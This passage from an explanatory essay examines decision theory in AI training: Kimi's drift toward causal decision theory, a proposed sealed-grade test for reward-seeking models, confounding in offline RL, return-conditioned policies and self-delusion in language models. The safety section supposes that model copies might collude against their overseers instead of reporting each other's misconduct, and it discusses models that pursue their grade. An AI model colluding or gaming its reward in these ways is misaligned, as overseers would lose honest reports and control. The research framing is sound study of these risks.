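Defecting is better by 1 whatever c is, so training reinforces it. But the group's average score is c, which falls to 0 as cooperation disappears. The same happens in Bell's version of Newcomb's problem, where taking two boxes always looks better by 5 and the agent becomes poorer as it learns to take both.

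Early in training, Kimi reasoned in one response that an identical copy would make the same choice, so it should cooperate. But the 16 responses were separate random draws from one policy. A single response could defect while the others cooperated, and training rewarded it for doing so. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought defecting was probably right here even under FDT. The training may therefore have taught Kimi the right choice for the way its responses were scored.

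Training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On the DTBench questions about views, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi answered "yes" in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 afterwards.

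The researchers used the simplest training setup they could devise that might show the effect. They don't expect companies to train models on this exact dilemma, and they think the pressure towards causal decision theory may be much weaker in more varied work with other agents. Later training could also reverse it.

The direction of such changes matters for safety. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, in the hope that each will report the others' misconduct. Copies that cooperate because they expect to choose alike might instead collude against the people overseeing them. A shift towards CDT could help in that setting.

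### A grade fixed in advance

None of these results shows how a reward-seeking model would reason about its own grade. Researchers could test this by fixing the grade before the model acts, while keeping it correlated with the model's choice.

Suppose the model has to write a report in one of two formats, A or B, which are equally good. Yesterday the grader predicted its choice and sealed a grade of 10 if it expected A and 0 if it expected B. Its predictions are right 90% of the time, and the model knows all this. Choosing B automatically adds 1 point. An evidential reward-seeker computes:

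Format A: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Format B: 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2

An evidential reward-seeker chooses A. A causal reward-seeker chooses B, because the sealed grade is already either 10 or 0 and B is better by 1 point in both cases. Unlike the tests in which a model breaks a promise to please its grader, this one separates the two theories because the choice can't influence most of the grade.

An FDT agent would also choose A, so the researchers would need other versions of the test. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes because the player can already see the contents, while FDT still recommends taking one. The researchers could similarly show the model its grade before it chooses a format. They could also replace the prediction with a coin toss, or set the grade only after the model has chosen.

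| How the grader sets the main grade | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By prediction, sealed | A | B | A |
| By prediction, visible to the model | B | B | A |
| By a coin toss, sealed | B | B | B |
| After the choice, with 10 points for A | A | A | A |

A model that doesn't care about its grade should choose much the same way in all four versions. Half of the trials should swap the roles of A and B, in case the model prefers one format. The description shouldn't resemble Newcomb's problem too closely, or the model may give the answer it thinks the experimenters want.

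Whether EDT and CDT disagree also depends on what the model knows about its own tendencies. Suppose the grader made its prediction by running a copy of the model with fresh random numbers, and the model already knows that it chooses A 60% of the time. Its choice gives it no further evidence about what the copy did, so EDT agrees with CDT. If the model doesn't know how often it chooses A, or if the copy used the same random numbers, its choice is still evidence about the grade.

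The researchers shouldn't train the model on the results before testing it. Rewards based on separate runs of a copy would teach it to choose B, as Kimi learned to defect, while rewards based on accurate predictions of each answer would teach it to choose A. Either way, the test would measure the effect of the new training rather than how the model reasoned before.

None of the works discussed here reports running this test, though somebody may have. DTBench asks models about hypothetical choices, and the experiment with Kimi measured how training changed its views. The experiments with invented documents about graders come closer, because they identify models that pursue a grade and change what those models believe about it. Such documents could test a model's decision theory by describing a grader that seals its grades in advance and leaving the model unsure which grade it has received.

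## Policies learned from records of past behaviour

The Q-learning agents that played Newcomb's problem learned from their own choices. Many systems can't do that, because trying things out would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A hospital, for example, can't let a program treat patients at random to learn which treatments work. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns instead from records of what other people or programs did. The people in the records usually had reasons for their choices, and if the records leave those reasons out, the program can mistake an action that is only a sign of an outcome for a cause of it.

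### A drug that seems to kill

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors gave a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

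The drug helps both groups, but the treated patients died more than twice as often as the untreated ones because most of them were already severely ill. If a program learns from these records without the severity column, its Q-values will be 0.635 for treating and 0.85 for not treating. It will withhold the drug from everyone and predict that 85% will survive, but only 65% will. If it treated everyone, 77.5% would survive.

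Let S stand for severity, Y for survival and a for the choice of treatment. The two sets of figures come from different formulas:

In the records: Pr(Y | a) = Σ_S Pr(S | a) · Pr(Y | S, a)

If the program decides: Pr(Y | do(a)) = Σ_S Pr(S) · Pr(Y | S, a)

A program trained on medical records may learn to withhold a drug because untreated patients tended to be healthier, although withholding it makes nobody healthier. Doctors gave the drug mostly to sicker patients, so in the records treatment is evidence of severe illness. The program makes the same calculation as evidential decision theory (EDT), which uses the probability that a patient is severely ill given that they are treated. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the patient is severely ill regardless of treatment, because the choice to treat doesn't affect how ill the patient already is.

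Copying the doctors is safer, but a program that imitated them without seeing how severe each case was would treat a random half of the patients, and 71.25% would survive. Under the doctors, 74.25% survived, because they gave the drug mostly to the patients it helped most.

A program that tosses a coin to decide each patient's treatment avoids the mistake, and its averages will approach 0.775 with the drug and 0.65 without it. But a program that doesn't explore may never correct the mistake. Suppose it starts with the Q-values from the records and always takes the action with the higher one. As it withholds the drug, its estimate for withholding falls from 0.85 towards 0.65. That is still above the 0.635 in the records for treatment, so the program never tries the drug and never corrects that figure.

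An evidential reasoner doesn't have to make this mistake either. The data that MacDermott and colleagues would collect for EDT include what each agent observed before it chose. The doctors' observation of severity corresponds to the "tickle" in Eells's defence. Once the records include it, the treatment provides no further evidence of severity, and EDT recommends the drug just as CDT does. Even if the records left severity out, an evidential program that knew it was choosing without observing severity wouldn't treat its own choice as a sign of how ill the patient was. The program in the example makes the same mistake as the robot that learned from the caretaker's records.

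### Asking for a high return

Some offline methods don't estimate the value of actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving a program the desired reward as a command. The program is trained on stretches of its own past experience. For each stretch, it calculates how much reward it collected and how long that took, then learns to treat what it did as the correct response to the command "get this much reward in this much time". A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. After training, a user can command a high reward.

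*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the kind of neural network that language models use. The model trains on sequences that list the return still to come, the situation and the action at each step. In use, an operator sets a target return, the model generates an action, the software subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. In one test, the model was trained only on random walks through a network of points, but it produced the shortest paths when the target was set to the highest return. It also did about as well as a leading value-based method on three of four Atari games, and better on most of the simulated robot tasks.

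Chance played little part in these tasks. Suppose instead that a program must choose between a safe 5 and a gamble with a 20% chance of paying 10 and otherwise nothing. In its records, people chose each option equally often. Every return of 10 came from the gamble, so a program asked for 10 always gambles and earns 2 on average. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that, in practice, operators generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, and that a target that is too high or too low usually harms performance.

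This error looks like evidential reasoning, because the program works with conditional probabilities and picks an act that goes with good news. But EDT would take the safe 5. The two methods put different things on either side of the bar:

| | Quantity | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[G \| a] | 5 | 2 |
| Asking for 10 | Pr(a \| G = 10) | 0 | 1 |

An evidential reasoner supposes that it has taken an act and works out how good that news would be, counting the gambles that fail as well as those that pay. The return-conditioned program supposes that the good result has already happened and works out which act probably came before it. By Bayes' rule,

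Pr(a | G = g) = Pr(G = g | a) · Pr(a) / Pr(G = g)

The probability of choosing an act therefore depends on how often it produced exactly the requested return and how often people in the records chose it. The formula doesn't include the result of a failed gamble, so the program would gamble just as often if failing meant losing 1,000. CDT also recommends the safe 5, since the choice is no evidence about anything upstream. The program's mistake is to attribute lucky results to the action.

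In this example the operator could simply ask for 5. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave a case in which a modest request fails too. There are three options, which appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and it accounts for a third of all the returns of 1. A program asked for 1 therefore picks it a third of the time, and earns on average

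⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

More data wouldn't help, because these proportions are already exact.

Paster and colleagues proved that such a program can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached adds nothing to what the earlier situations and actions show about how chance events turned out. A return of 10 fails this test because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into clusters in such a way that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help to predict the random events in it. It then replaces each run's return with the average for its cluster. With the safe 5 and the gamble, lucky and unlucky gambles would share a cluster with an average of 2. An operator who asked for 5 would get the safe option, and no run would carry the label 10. In the experiments, the maximum average return was 1 on every task:

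| | Decision Transformer | CQL (value-based) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling task | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL is a cautious form of Q-learning for recorded data. It averages over good and bad luck, so it performed well on the gamble. Training the Decision Transformer on twenty times as much data from the game 2048 didn't improve its score.

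Schmidhuber anticipated the difficulty in his 2019 proposal, suggesting that in environments with randomness the commands should refer to expected rewards rather than the rewards actually received. Štrupl, Faccio, Schmidhuber and colleagues then proved, in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022), that one version of his method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy in such environments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), another proof from 2022 guarantees the best policy only if the environment has almost no randomness, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action.

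Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, objected that ESPER overlooks randomness in rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. They replace the return with a learned summary of each run, which is trained to contain no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and action already provide. The method then uses a separate estimate of the average return to pick the best summary. Given a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100, it takes the sure 10. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recorded games for a similar purpose, so that a program can learn to play against opponents.

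*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses these programs' inability to combine the best parts of different runs, but not the problem of luck. Its target is the highest return that the recorded behaviour could have produced from the present situation, which is still 10 in the gamble example.

### Copying only the successes

A simpler relative of these methods is common in the training of language models. Developers have a model write many answers, keep the ones that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that doing this exactly never lowers the success rate. The reason is easy to see for a single decision. Let π₀(a) be the old probability of an action, Q(a) its success rate, and V the overall success rate. The share of successes that came from a is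 π₀(a)Q(a)/V, so the new success rate is

Σ_a π₀(a) · Q(a)² / V = E[Q²] / E[Q] ≥ E[Q] = V

The gain can be very small. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

The guarantee holds only if "success" matches what the designers want. Russo shows how to convert numerical returns into successes without distorting them, by treating each return as a probability of success. In the example with the gamble, a return of 10 always counts as a success, 5 counts half the time, and 0 never counts. Imitating the successes then raises the share of safe choices from one half to five sevenths, and the average return from 3.5 to about 4.1. But if only returns above 5 count, the program imitates only the winning gambles, and its average return falls to 2.

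High thresholds can help. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. A moderately high threshold works better than the undistorted method because the reliable option usually passes it and the others usually don't. An extreme threshold favours the volatile options, and the new policy does worse than the old one.

Russo's proof also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the choices, which isn't true of the hospital's records without the severity column. Of the 1,485 survivors, 635 received the drug, so a program that imitated the treatment of survivors would treat about 43% of patients. About 70.3% of patients would survive, compared with 71.25% for the program that copied all the doctors' decisions.

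### A model that believes its own guesses

A model can also go wrong even when its records are accurate and it is given no target return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

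Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the records, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert chose that box. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to the prize being there before the box is opened, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

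Their cure is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model then observes, the two ways of updating are

Action as evidence: Pr(θ | a, o) ∝ Pr(θ) · Pr(a | θ) · Pr(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: Pr(θ | do(a), o) ∝ Pr(θ) · Pr(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out Pr(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way. The model can still learn from what follows its action, but not from the fact that it took that action. The chance of a prize therefore remains one half until the model opens the box.

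The distinction affects choices as well as beliefs. Suppose the model can take a sure payment worth 0.7 of the prize instead of opening a box. It values either box at 1 and refuses the payment if it treats its action as evidence, but values each box at 0.5 and accepts if it treats its action as an intervention. As in the hospital example, an evidential reasoner that took into account that it was guessing would also accept, because its guess would be no evidence about the prize.

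The delusion can be hard to correct, as a longer example shows. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model initially considers each machine equally likely to be best, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence of which machine is best, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the loss divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, even though the only real evidence, the loss, counts against it. If the model instead treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8%.

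Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times in all. The model that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines at first and favoured the best one by the end of every run.

They distinguish self-delusion from ordinary confounding in recorded data. The hospital's program is an example of confounding, because it misjudges the drug before it has treated anyone. The model with the boxes deludes itself: it is right about the expert and makes mistakes only when its own choice enters the history. They explain the failure of return-conditioned policies similarly. Setting a target is also an action, but a program that conditions on the target wrongly treats it as evidence about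 hidden facts.

The delusion does little harm if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Otherwise, training has to prevent it. Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act while an expert who knows the hidden fact watches. At each step, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training adjusts the model to predict that action. The history continues from what the model did, so the model learns not to treat its own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact.

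This doesn't work with records alone. If the model opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't contain what the expert would have done next. Another record that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021 and noted that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a related error in driving. When a human driver brakes for a hazard, a dashboard indicator lights up. A program trained on recordings of this driving may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. Once it brakes for any reason, its braking keeps the light on, so it keeps braking.

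### Language models that continue their own text

A language model conditions on its own earlier words as well as the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. In the text models learn from, people who say what is on a menu have usually read it, so a model that treats its own statement the same way takes its guess as evidence of what the menu contains.

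Some experiments have found behaviour of this kind. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave language models problems like the one with the slot machines, but with ten options. Gemma2 2B, a small model from Google, tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, even when that action gave low rewards, and it became more certain the more often the action appeared. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this, but it settled too early on the best option it had tried so far. The small model's behaviour resembles the run in which Ortega's model kept playing machine 3, but it could also be simple copying of repeated text, without any inference about which option is best. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by presenting the same list of choices once as an expert's and once as random picks. Only a model that draws inferences from the choices would be expected to respond differently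 in the two cases.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how mistakes in a model's history affect its later answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models made almost no errors on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Wrong earlier totals can't explain this by themselves, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

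Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training to predict likely text, since text with many mistakes probably continues with more. This is close to Ortega's account, with the writer's reliability as the hidden fact. Suppose half of all writers are careful and make errors 1% of the time, and half are careless and make them 20% of the time. The chance of an error then rises from 10.5% to about 19% after a single mistake. This is correct as a prediction about an unknown writer, but a model that generates its answers from the prediction makes the additional errors itself, even if it could have added the numbers correctly.

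The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could keep a counter correct, which only required adding 1, in conditions where it got the running total wrong. Larger models kept correct totals for more turns, but size alone didn't make them less sensitive to errors in their history. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier errors. A plausible explanation is that a model working out the sum afresh relies on the numbers to be added rather than on how a text with so many mistakes would probably continue.
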